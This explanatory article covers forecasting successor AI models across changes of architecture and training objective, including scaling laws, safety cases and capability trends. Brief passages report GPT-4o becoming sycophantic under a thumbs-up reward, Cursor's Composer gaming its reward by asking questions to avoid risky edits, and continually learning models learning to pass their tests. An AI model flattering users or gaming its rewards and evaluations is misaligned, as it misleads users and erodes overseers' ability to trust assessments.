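# Predicting AI systems whose architecture, representations or training objectives change between versions

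## What changes between versions of an AI model, and what is assumed to stay the same?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek release their models in versions, often a few months apart. Each new version reuses much of the design, training data and methods of older ones, and sometimes their weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Such a series is called a model lineage. When people apply evidence about one version to a later one, the earlier version is called the predecessor and the later one the successor.

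A developer planning a new model has only older models to study, and even once the new one is running, much of what people believe about it comes from experience with the last one. Relying on this evidence seems reasonable if the successor is just a larger copy, trained for longer on more text. Its relevance is harder to judge when the developer has also changed the network's architecture or training objective.

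### How developers build a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each layer passes lists of numbers to the next, and the model uses the last layer's output to assign a probability to every possible next token.

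Training starts with pretraining on an enormous body of text. The model guesses each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the true token becomes more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the collection of texts, and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, given all the tokens before it. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers keep almost the same formula and change the data. The model now sees a request together with a good answer, and only the answer's tokens count.

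In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model has no text to copy. It writes responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate them, and the update makes highly rated responses more likely (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). In the variant that DeepSeek uses in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model answers each question several times, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

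Real training runs are more complicated than this. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this repetition as usual for frontier models. Many developers also add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and the later stages, typically using 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected mathematics, science and code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A developer can change any of these stages between versions without changing the others.

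### Architecture, representation and objective

The architecture is the fixed plan of the network's computation: its layers, how they connect, and how often each is used. (A model with recurrent depth, for instance, passes its activity through the same layers several times before it writes a token.) A common change of architecture replaces dense layers with a mixture of experts. In a dense feed-forward layer every weight takes part in processing every token. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) writes the standard form as

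$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A mixture of experts has $N$ smaller networks $E_1, \dots, E_N$ in its place, plus a gate $G$ that gives most of them a weight of zero for any particular token:

$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, switched its Mellum models from a dense to a mixture-of-experts design in 2026. The first Mellum was a dense model with 4 billion weights. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which has about 12 billion weights and 64 experts in each layer. Each token uses only eight of those experts, so about 2.5 billion weights are active at a time. The new model is therefore three times as large as the old one by total weights but smaller by active weights, which makes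 "size" difficult to use as an input to a forecast.

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes a piece of information. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting weights, may both correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia while encoding that fact in quite different patterns of activity. The dense layer above shows why this is possible. Shuffling the rows of $W_1$, and the columns of $W_2$ to match, moves every internal unit but leaves the layer's output exactly the same for every input. The pretraining formula contains only output probabilities, so it has no term that would keep the representations fixed. How much they change from one version to the next is an empirical question.

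The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. DeepSeek changed this objective when it built R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the company applied reinforcement learning to an existing pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with one reward for correct answers and another for putting the reasoning in the required format. The model began to reflect on its own work, try alternative approaches, mix languages and write text that was hard to read, though DeepSeek had not written a reward for any of these behaviors.

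R1-Zero is a fairly clean case of a new objective on an old architecture, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, is close to the reverse. Its engineers started from the weights of the previous version, V3.1-Terminus, and replaced full attention with sparse attention, in which each token draws on at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens. They matched the training data to the predecessor's and kept the later training stages the same. Benchmark scores were similar, user ratings on a public comparison site closely matched, and the new model scored four points higher on one outside test of long documents, so the evidence from the old version carried over well for those properties. But although the engineers intended to change only the attention, they let every weight in the model change during a further 944 billion tokens of training. The internal representations could therefore have changed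 too, and tests of outputs can't settle whether they did.

It is uncommon for only one thing to change between versions. In Mellum 2, JetBrains changed the architecture, added a second prediction task to pretraining, and turned a code-completion tool into an assistant trained partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps V3's general mixture-of-experts design but has new attention, new connections between layers and a different optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the weights). When such a model behaves differently from its predecessor, an outsider is unlikely to be able to tell which change was responsible.

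### What a version name leaves out

A model's name doesn't show these changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year without changing its name, and the last of them added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The Chinese developer Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the new release has a different type of attention in 24 of its 93 layers, although its name suggests a minor update.

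A single name can also cover two architectures. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 each come in a dense and a mixture-of-experts version. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compared all four models on reproducing known security flaws in software. On the tasks where results differed between models, each Qwen 3.5 model succeeded in 1 of 12 runs and each Qwen 3.6 model in 4 of 12. The generation number therefore predicted success better than architecture did on these tasks, although twelve runs is a small sample. The architectures also differed greatly in speed, with the median Qwen 3.6 run taking 619 seconds on the mixture-of-experts model and 4,492 seconds on the dense one.

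Outsiders can make comparisons like these because the developers published the weights. For closed models, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose, and companies have been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their openness and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may reflect new questions and newly added companies, but scores also fell for most of the companies rated in both years, by 14 points for OpenAI and 29 for Meta. The companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, two of the most useful things to know when judging how much a new version differs from the last.

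### The inference from predecessor to successor

People carry evidence across versions for two main purposes. One is to make a forecast, a statement in advance about what a model will do or how well it will do it. The other is to support a safety case, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define as a documented, structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. Forecasts and safety cases look very different on the page, but where they lean on older models they share a skeleton:

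1. The predecessor had property P.
2. The successor is relevantly similar to the predecessor.
3. So the successor has P.

P might be a refusal to help with weapons, or a failure rate below one in a thousand. In a forecast, P is often a relationship, such as the rate at which errors fall as computing power grows. Developers can usually establish the first line by measurement. Nearly all the difficulty is in the second line, particularly in the word "relevantly".

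Two versions of a model need to be similar in the ways that matter for P. Mellum 2 has the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) as the first Mellum, so a count of how many tokens a file takes up carries over perfectly, whatever else JetBrains changed, but an estimate of how much computation each token needs doesn't carry over at all. Before relying on old evidence, one therefore needs some idea of what produced P in the predecessor and whether that cause is still there, which often nobody knows. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) caution in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that finding the same failure in several descendants of a model doesn't establish that they inherited it, since they may have picked it up separately from a shared cause.

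Similarity in obvious features such as size and architecture can also mislead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the OctoThinker experiment, in which one reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in a Qwen model but failed entirely on a Llama model. Size and architecture did not explain the difference. Qwen's mid-training was rich in worked reasoning, unlike Llama's, so Qwen already tended to correct itself and the rewards could strengthen that tendency. The two models come from separate lineages, so the result is not direct evidence about versions within one lineage. It does show that the relevant similarity can lie in a training stage that a comparison of model sizes would not reveal.

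Engineers in aviation and nuclear power face a milder form of this problem. As Lee and colleagues explain, traditional safety cases rest on detailed specifications and stable architectures, and once engineers have validated a system, the safety argument largely holds until the next design change. AI developers change their designs every few months and have no full specification of behaviour to check each new model against. In practice, they often argue instead that the system is no worse than some baseline.

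### Surprises that testing can and cannot remove

Developers can learn some things about a new version of a model simply by running it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor, the maker of a code editor, collects users' reactions to its coding model Composer, updates the weights, and tests the new version, because it may be worse than the old one "in unexpected ways". If it is worse, Cursor need not deploy it. Because a wrong guess wastes only a few hours, Cursor doesn't have to predict much about each version in advance.

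Testing prevents only the surprises that the tests cover. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025, which used the thumbs-up reward, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The right tests would have caught the problem, and the model was available to test. People at OpenAI had also been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

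Developers must make other decisions before there is a model to test, including whether to start a training run at all, how much security the resulting weights will need, and what monitoring should be in place when the model first acts. At that point they have only evidence about earlier models and whatever theory connects those models to the new one. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover an AI system's capabilities after training rather than defining them beforehand, which makes these early decisions risky. Testing partly trained versions helps, but only until training moves to a new stage. Even a thorough examination of DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, would have covered the model before the reinforcement learning in which R1-Zero's reflective behavior appeared.

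### Models that keep changing in use

The discussion so far assumes that a version does not change after release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the model is frozen before it is evaluated, the evaluator's report describes the model that people use. Under continual learning, a model's weights keep changing while it is in use. A chatbot that looks up notes from past conversations is not learning in this sense, because its weights stay the same. With continual learning, the successor may be the same model a few hours later. The inference from old version to new then has to hold again at every update, and small errors can add up.

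The Initiative illustrates the danger with an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction. People who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. Cursor's five-hour cycle already moves towards this kind of learning, though each version is still frozen and tested before release. The cycle has produced a similar drift in practice. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions instead. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and rewrote the reward.

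The leading models did not yet have full continual learning when the Initiative wrote in January 2026, and in June *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) still listed it as something existing models could not do. The paper's method, which Google publicised in October, gives a model scheduled offline periods in which it moves what it has learned in use into its long-term weights. Because such a model keeps changing after it is tested, an evaluation of it has what the Initiative calls a half-life. Evaluators could test the model continuously, but if it learns from the tests, it may simply learn to pass them.

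## Do scaling laws hold when the architecture changes?

Developers usually forecast a new model's performance before building it, using a curve fitted to earlier models. The formula for this curve, called a scaling law, describes how error falls at a fairly steady rate as computing power grows. If the new model is a larger copy of its predecessor, its expected error lies further along the same curve. A new architecture may follow a different curve, so a formula that fitted every earlier model could still give the wrong forecast.

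### The standard formula

The most-cited scaling law takes its name from Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, write it as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each true next token in text it has not trained on. A lower loss means better prediction. $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are penalties for a finite model and finite data. The coefficients $A$ and $B$ set their size, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

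*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the constants $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With these, a model with $N$ = 1 billion weights and $D$ = 20 billion training tokens has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. A model with ten times as many weights and tokens has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so using 100 times as much compute halves the reducible loss, the part above $E$.

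Developers often want the loss as a function of computing power alone. If they always split a budget $C$ between model size and data in the best way, the two penalties merge into one:

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-c}, \qquad c = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

For the constants above, $c$ is about 0.154. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line. Changing the coefficient $k$ moves the line up or down, and changing the exponent $c$ changes its slope. Much of the argument about new architectures is over whether they change $k$ or $c$.

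### What the constants depend on

Bryant and Liu say that a single fit holds only for one architecture family, one distribution of training data and one training recipe, including the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and batch size. A developer who changes any of these has to refit all the constants. In principle $E$ should depend only on the text, but the other four constants can all change.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, kept the data the same and changed the architecture. They compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which pass activity through a shared middle block of layers two, four or eight times. Every model did 20 layers' worth of computation per token, so the looped ones had fewer distinct weights. Separate fits gave these constants:

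| Passes through the block | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 58 | 0.251 | 150 | 0.267 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 33 | 0.216 | 910 | 0.365 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.191 | 1,300 | 0.388 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 41 | 0.235 | 780 | 0.362 | 1.69 |

These constants can only be interpreted together. $B$ is almost nine times larger for the four-pass models than for the ordinary ones, yet their data penalty at 1 billion tokens is smaller (0.42 against 0.59) because $\beta$ is larger too. All four kinds of model were trained on the same text, so $E$, in the last column, should be identical in every row. It varies by 0.13, which gives an idea of how precise the constants are. Schwethelm and colleagues warn against comparing the exponents directly across rows, and instead compare the lowest loss each architecture reaches for a given budget.

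### Fitting on small runs

Their experiment illustrates how developers fit such a curve. They chose six budgets, from about $5 \times 10^{17}$ to $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, and at each budget trained models of several widths, giving the wider ones fewer tokens to keep the total compute the same. This took 116 training runs. They then searched for the constants that brought the formula's predictions closest to the measured losses, starting from 500 random guesses because a single search can stop at constants that aren't the best.

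A developer extrapolates by putting a larger $N$ and $D$ into the fitted formula. Schwethelm and colleagues checked one consequence of their fits by training an ordinary model and a four-pass looped model at about 20 times the largest budget used for the fits. The looped model's loss was 0.061 higher, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 from the small runs, so the difference between these two architectures carried over well.

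Absolute loss is harder to predict. Bryant and Liu refitted the Chinchilla formula to five published collections of language-model runs, leaving out roughly the tenth of each collection that used the most compute. The typical error on the held-out runs was between 2% and 10% of the loss, even though each fit covered a single training recipe. An error of that size can easily exceed the difference between two competing architectures.

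Even a curve that closely fits the small runs may predict larger ones poorly. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, fitted curves to the error rate of an image classifier. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the measured points almost equally well. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but the curve with 0.40 gave the best predictions for larger amounts of data. Leaving the irreducible loss $E$ out of the formula can also change the fitted exponent, by a factor of nearly two for one family of language models, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

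Mistakes like these have been expensive even when the architecture did not change. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used their scaling laws to advise developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. As Gundlach and colleagues recount, later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's models, a failure to count some of the weights, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

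### Curves that cross

Suppose a developer compares an old design with a new one, measuring computing power $C$ in multiples of a pilot run's. The old design's reducible loss is $C^{-0.05}$ and the new one's is $1.1 \times C^{-0.07}$. The new design's loss is 10% higher in the pilot, where $C = 1$, but it falls faster. The two losses are equal when $C^{0.02} = 1.1$, which gives $C = 1.1^{50}$, or about 117.

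How much is the new design worth after that? One measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old design's computing power would have to grow to match the new design. To find it, set the old design's loss at some budget $C_{\text{old}}$ equal to the new design's loss at $C$:

$$C_{\text{old}}^{-0.05} = 1.1 \times C^{-0.07} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C} = \frac{C^{0.4}}{1.1^{20}}$$

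| Computing power (pilot = 1) | Old design's reducible loss | New design's reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.678 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.577 | 5.9 |

At 10,000 times the pilot's computing power, the new design's reducible loss is only 8.5% lower, but the old design would need 5.9 times as much computing power to match it. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in computing power because the exponents are so small. The gain also depends on which design's computing power is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues fix the old design's and calculate how much the new one needs to reach the same loss. If the old design uses 10,000 times the pilot's computing power, the new one needs about 2,800 times, a 3.6-fold gain.

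A developer who stopped at 10 times the pilot would have seen the new design lose every comparison. The trend could have shown that the new design would eventually overtake the old one, but only with very precise measurements. The curves would cross at about 575 times the pilot if the new design's exponent were 0.065 instead of 0.07, and at about 45 times if it were 0.075.

Scaling laws fitted to small runs can be wrong about when one model design will overtake another, as Xiao (2024) found in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*. Xiao compared transformers trained with a carefully tuned baseline recipe to a modified version with a different activation function, wider feed-forward layers, stronger weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and a rule that rescaled each training update. The modified version did better in small runs. Xiao fitted a curve to five runs of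 each, up to 40 exaflops ($4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs), and extrapolated. The modified version departed from its curve at around 300 exaflops, less than 10 times the compute of the largest fitted run, and the baseline departed from its own at around 1,000, less than 30 times. The fitted curves cross at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops, but the baseline overtook the modified version at 200 to 300.

An error that large would have led a developer to choose the wrong design for any run between those two points. Xiao could not identify the cause, and it is hard to tell how much of the error came from architecture because the two versions also differed in their training recipes. Five runs are also very few for fitting three constants. Xiao did explain a simpler case, in which two rules for setting the learning rate gave nearly identical results up to a certain model width and then diverged, because a rate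 that suited small models was wrong for large ones. This kind of problem bends the scaling curve but can't be detected in small runs. Xiao notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed accurate extrapolations over factors of 1,000 and more, but the conditions that made them possible remain unclear.

### Comparisons of architectures

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues made the first large comparison in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion weights, on the same text for the same number of steps. They fitted a straight line to each architecture's improvement with computing power and compared the slopes. The plain transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54. A variant with gated feed-forward layers was close, at 0.49, while the Performer, which replaces ordinary attention with a cheaper approximation,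 had a slope of only 0.25. Rankings also changed with model size. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, did slightly better than the plain transformer on some language tasks at the smallest sizes but worse at larger ones.

Tay and colleagues advised caution about using an architecture that drastically alters attention for an expensive run. Some of the slopes they measured may be unreliable. They admit that they scaled up their largest mixture-of-experts model badly, so its low slope of 0.23 is weak evidence about that design. Mixture-of-experts models and models with altered attention have both performed much better since.

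**Mixture of experts.** The $N$ in the standard formula is ambiguous for these models because their total and active weights differ. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) deals with this by adding the number of experts to the formula as a variable. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that their efficiency advantage over dense models grows with the compute budget. Its fitted law predicts that at $10^{22}$ FLOPs, a model using about 3% of its experts per token is more than seven times as efficient as a dense one. The researchers fitted the law on designs less than six times as efficient as dense models, and it accurately predicted the efficiency of designs above that level. This is a fairly demanding test, though all the designs belonged to the same broad family.

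**Hybrid attention.** Ordinary attention needs much more computation on long texts because it compares each token with all the earlier ones. Linear attention and related recurrent layers keep a running summary of fixed size, and hybrid models mix both kinds of layer. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted curves for several mixtures and found that hybrids consistently outperformed ordinary attention alone. A mixture with seven linear layers for each ordinary one did well at high compute budgets. The developers used that ratio in the larger of their two models and four to one in the smaller.

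*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) probably provides the cleanest comparison. The researchers replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, with recurrent layers, and kept the size and training recipe nearly the same. The hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It reached the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, with 49% fewer tokens, a gain of nearly 2. Smaller and more tightly controlled experiments also found that hybrids learned more from each token.

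**Looped models.** Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models did worse than ordinary ones trained with the same computing power. A four-pass model with 410 million weights matched an ordinary model with 580 million but took as much computing power to train as one with 1 billion. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) instead added passes as training went on, so that the model grew. This changed the exponent, and the savings increased with scale. Their model with 7.4 billion weights matched the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmark tasks with about 20 times less computing power, though some of that saving probably comes from improvements in data and training methods since GPT-3's release in 2020. The two teams reached opposite conclusions about loops, apparently because they added them at different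 points in training.

### Do new designs tilt the curve or only shift it?

If a new architecture changes only the coefficient of the scaling law, the developer can easily forecast its performance by training a few small models, measuring how far the curve has shifted, and keeping the old slope. If the exponent changes, the new architecture's lead or deficit in small runs is a poor guide to how it will compare with the old one in large runs.

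Gundlach and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that a change of architecture can change the scaling exponent. They used the same data to compare modern transformers, 2017-style transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The compute exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

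Their estimates, extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, imply that all the improvements they considered made training about 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. These figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and the extrapolation spans several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25%, while keeping the curve fixed to its measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size.

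If Gundlach and colleagues are right, forecasts that assume a fixed yearly improvement in algorithms may be unreliable. Computing budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period, so part of the apparent steady progress in algorithms may have come from running one good algorithm at larger and larger scales. The measured rate also depends on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues assume, from earlier studies, that mixture-of-experts transformers have a constant twofold efficiency gain over dense transformers. Under that assumption, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to dense transformers. Extending the LSTM-based trend therefore wouldn't tell a developer whether the next model will beat the current one.

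*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a different explanation for the same finding. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more computing power and were looking for such methods. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might have found others. The past bias toward large scales would then be partly a result of what researchers were looking for, and it need not continue.

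However, there is a lot of evidence that most changes barely affect the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues themselves found that undoing four major improvements made since 2017, in activation functions, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedules, moved the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Changing the optimizer also made little difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed historical models, also tested letting the exponents change over time and found that this contributed very little to past progress.

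*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesises from this pattern that details of architecture and data change the coefficients but not the exponents. It proposes that the exponents come from features that nearly all language models share, such as the softmax function, which turns a model's outputs into probabilities. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives this some theoretical support by deriving when adding experts mainly changes the coefficients. Chen and colleagues' results do not fit the hypothesis, because they report a smaller change of exponent even in an ordinary transformer, after adding an operation that normalises activity and feeds in the output of an earlier block. Outside language, *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on models of forces between atoms in which building the right symmetry into the network changed all the exponents.

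Keeping the old slope seems a reasonable default for ordinary improvements within the transformer family, but it is a poor one for a change as deep as LSTM to transformer, or for models that grow during training. Assuming a slope also does not make the shift predictable. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their improvements, including the move from LSTM to transformer, they measured a 7.9-fold gain in small models, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains gave 21.7. A developer who changes several things at once therefore cannot work out the total gain by testing each change separately.

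### Predicting one architecture from another

A richer formula might avoid the need for refitting. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that can include model size, dataset size, training steps, steps of computation at the time of use, and settings such as the learning rate. It also allows for bends, where the slope changes. Compared with five alternatives, it extrapolated best on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks.

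The formula is unified across those quantities, but it has no input that describes the architecture. Caballero and colleagues fit separate constants for transformers and recurrent networks, and for each of their image models. A developer with a new architecture could reuse the form of the formula but would have to train small models of that architecture to fit the constants again.

Schwethelm and colleagues come closer to a formula that spans architectures, because their designs differ in something they can count. They replaced $N$ in the standard formula with an effective number of weights:

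$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the weights used once per token, $N_{\text{rec}}$ those in the looped block, and $r$ the number of passes. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new blocks, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The best value was 0.46. With it, one formula with six constants described all 116 runs about as well as four separate fits with 20 constants between them.

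But they needed runs of looped models to find $\varphi$, because runs of ordinary transformers alone could not show how much a loop contributes. The value also changed when they changed the design again. Adding parallel channels between the loops raised it to 0.65, and a training method that saves compute by calculating corrections only for the last few passes lowered it to 0.38. Formulas like this can predict how a model will respond to more of a known component.

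### From loss to particular abilities

People usually care more about whether a model can write working code or find a security flaw than about its loss, and the relationship between loss and such abilities can change with the architecture.

In Tay and colleagues' results, models with lower pretraining loss sometimes scored worse after fine-tuning. A network using lightweight convolutions, which mix only nearby tokens, had a pretraining loss of 1.95 and scored 70.3 on a reading-comprehension test, while a plain transformer with a slightly worse loss of 2.02 scored 81.9. Their version of ALBERT, a design that shares weights across all its layers, improved in loss from 2.36 to 2.20 as it grew from small to large, but its score on the same test fell from 77.1 to 27.3, where a forecast based on loss would have predicted a rise.

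The Olmo comparison is a milder and more modern case. The hybrid had lower loss, but after pretraining it scored worse on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). It scored better on mathematics. After both models went through mid-training, the hybrid was ahead in all the main areas, including code. Judging its coding ability from the pretrained model would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the finished one. By contrast, earlier comparisons that Schwethelm and colleagues cite found looped models behind ordinary models on loss and factual knowledge, but level or ahead on reasoning tests.

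Loss also depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it, so the losses of two versions can't be compared if the developer has changed either. Reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in ways that a pretraining loss curve does not capture. Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by extrapolating task scores directly, as Caballero and colleagues do with some success for common-sense reasoning tests.

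Direct extrapolation is least reliable for abilities that appear suddenly. Caballero and colleagues studied a small network that makes no visible progress on an artificial puzzle for the first few hundred training steps and then improves quickly. Their formula could predict the improvement only when some of the fitted points lay close enough to the bend in the curve. This was still true when they simulated the curve without noise, as if averaging over unlimited training runs. For a new architecture, a developer has no points near the bend until someone has trained models of that architecture that are nearly large enough to have the ability.

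## How have forecasts of AI capability fared when training methods changed?

Fitting a scaling law for a new architecture requires training models of that architecture. Outsiders usually can't do this, so many forecasters leave out the design and extend a line fitted to the best models' scores over time. The only input to this forecast is a date, so forecasters can still use it when a developer changes the architecture or training objective, but it may be wrong. The line reflects how quickly developers improved their models in the past, including through new methods, and the forecaster assumes that pace will continue. If the pace changes permanently, the trend has a structural break, and the old line no longer fits new data.

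### How the scores are computed

Single benchmarks are poor material for long trends, because models often go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them within a few years. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

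$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an $\alpha_b$ of 0.2, the formula predicts a score of 12% for a model at 130, 50% for one at 140 and 88% for one at 150. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. It can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

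The index has no natural unit, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays skilled contractors to do most of its software, machine-learning and security tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of the form

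$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets the steepness, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by its doubling time. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

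### The acceleration of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without this kind of training. The index rose by 6 points a year on the line for models without it and 14 on the line for reasoning models.

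A forecaster who knew the right starting level in September 2024 but used the old slope would have been 16 points too low after two years. Extending the old line would have produced a larger error, because the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above it. By September 2026 the two lines were about 20 points apart, the same as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

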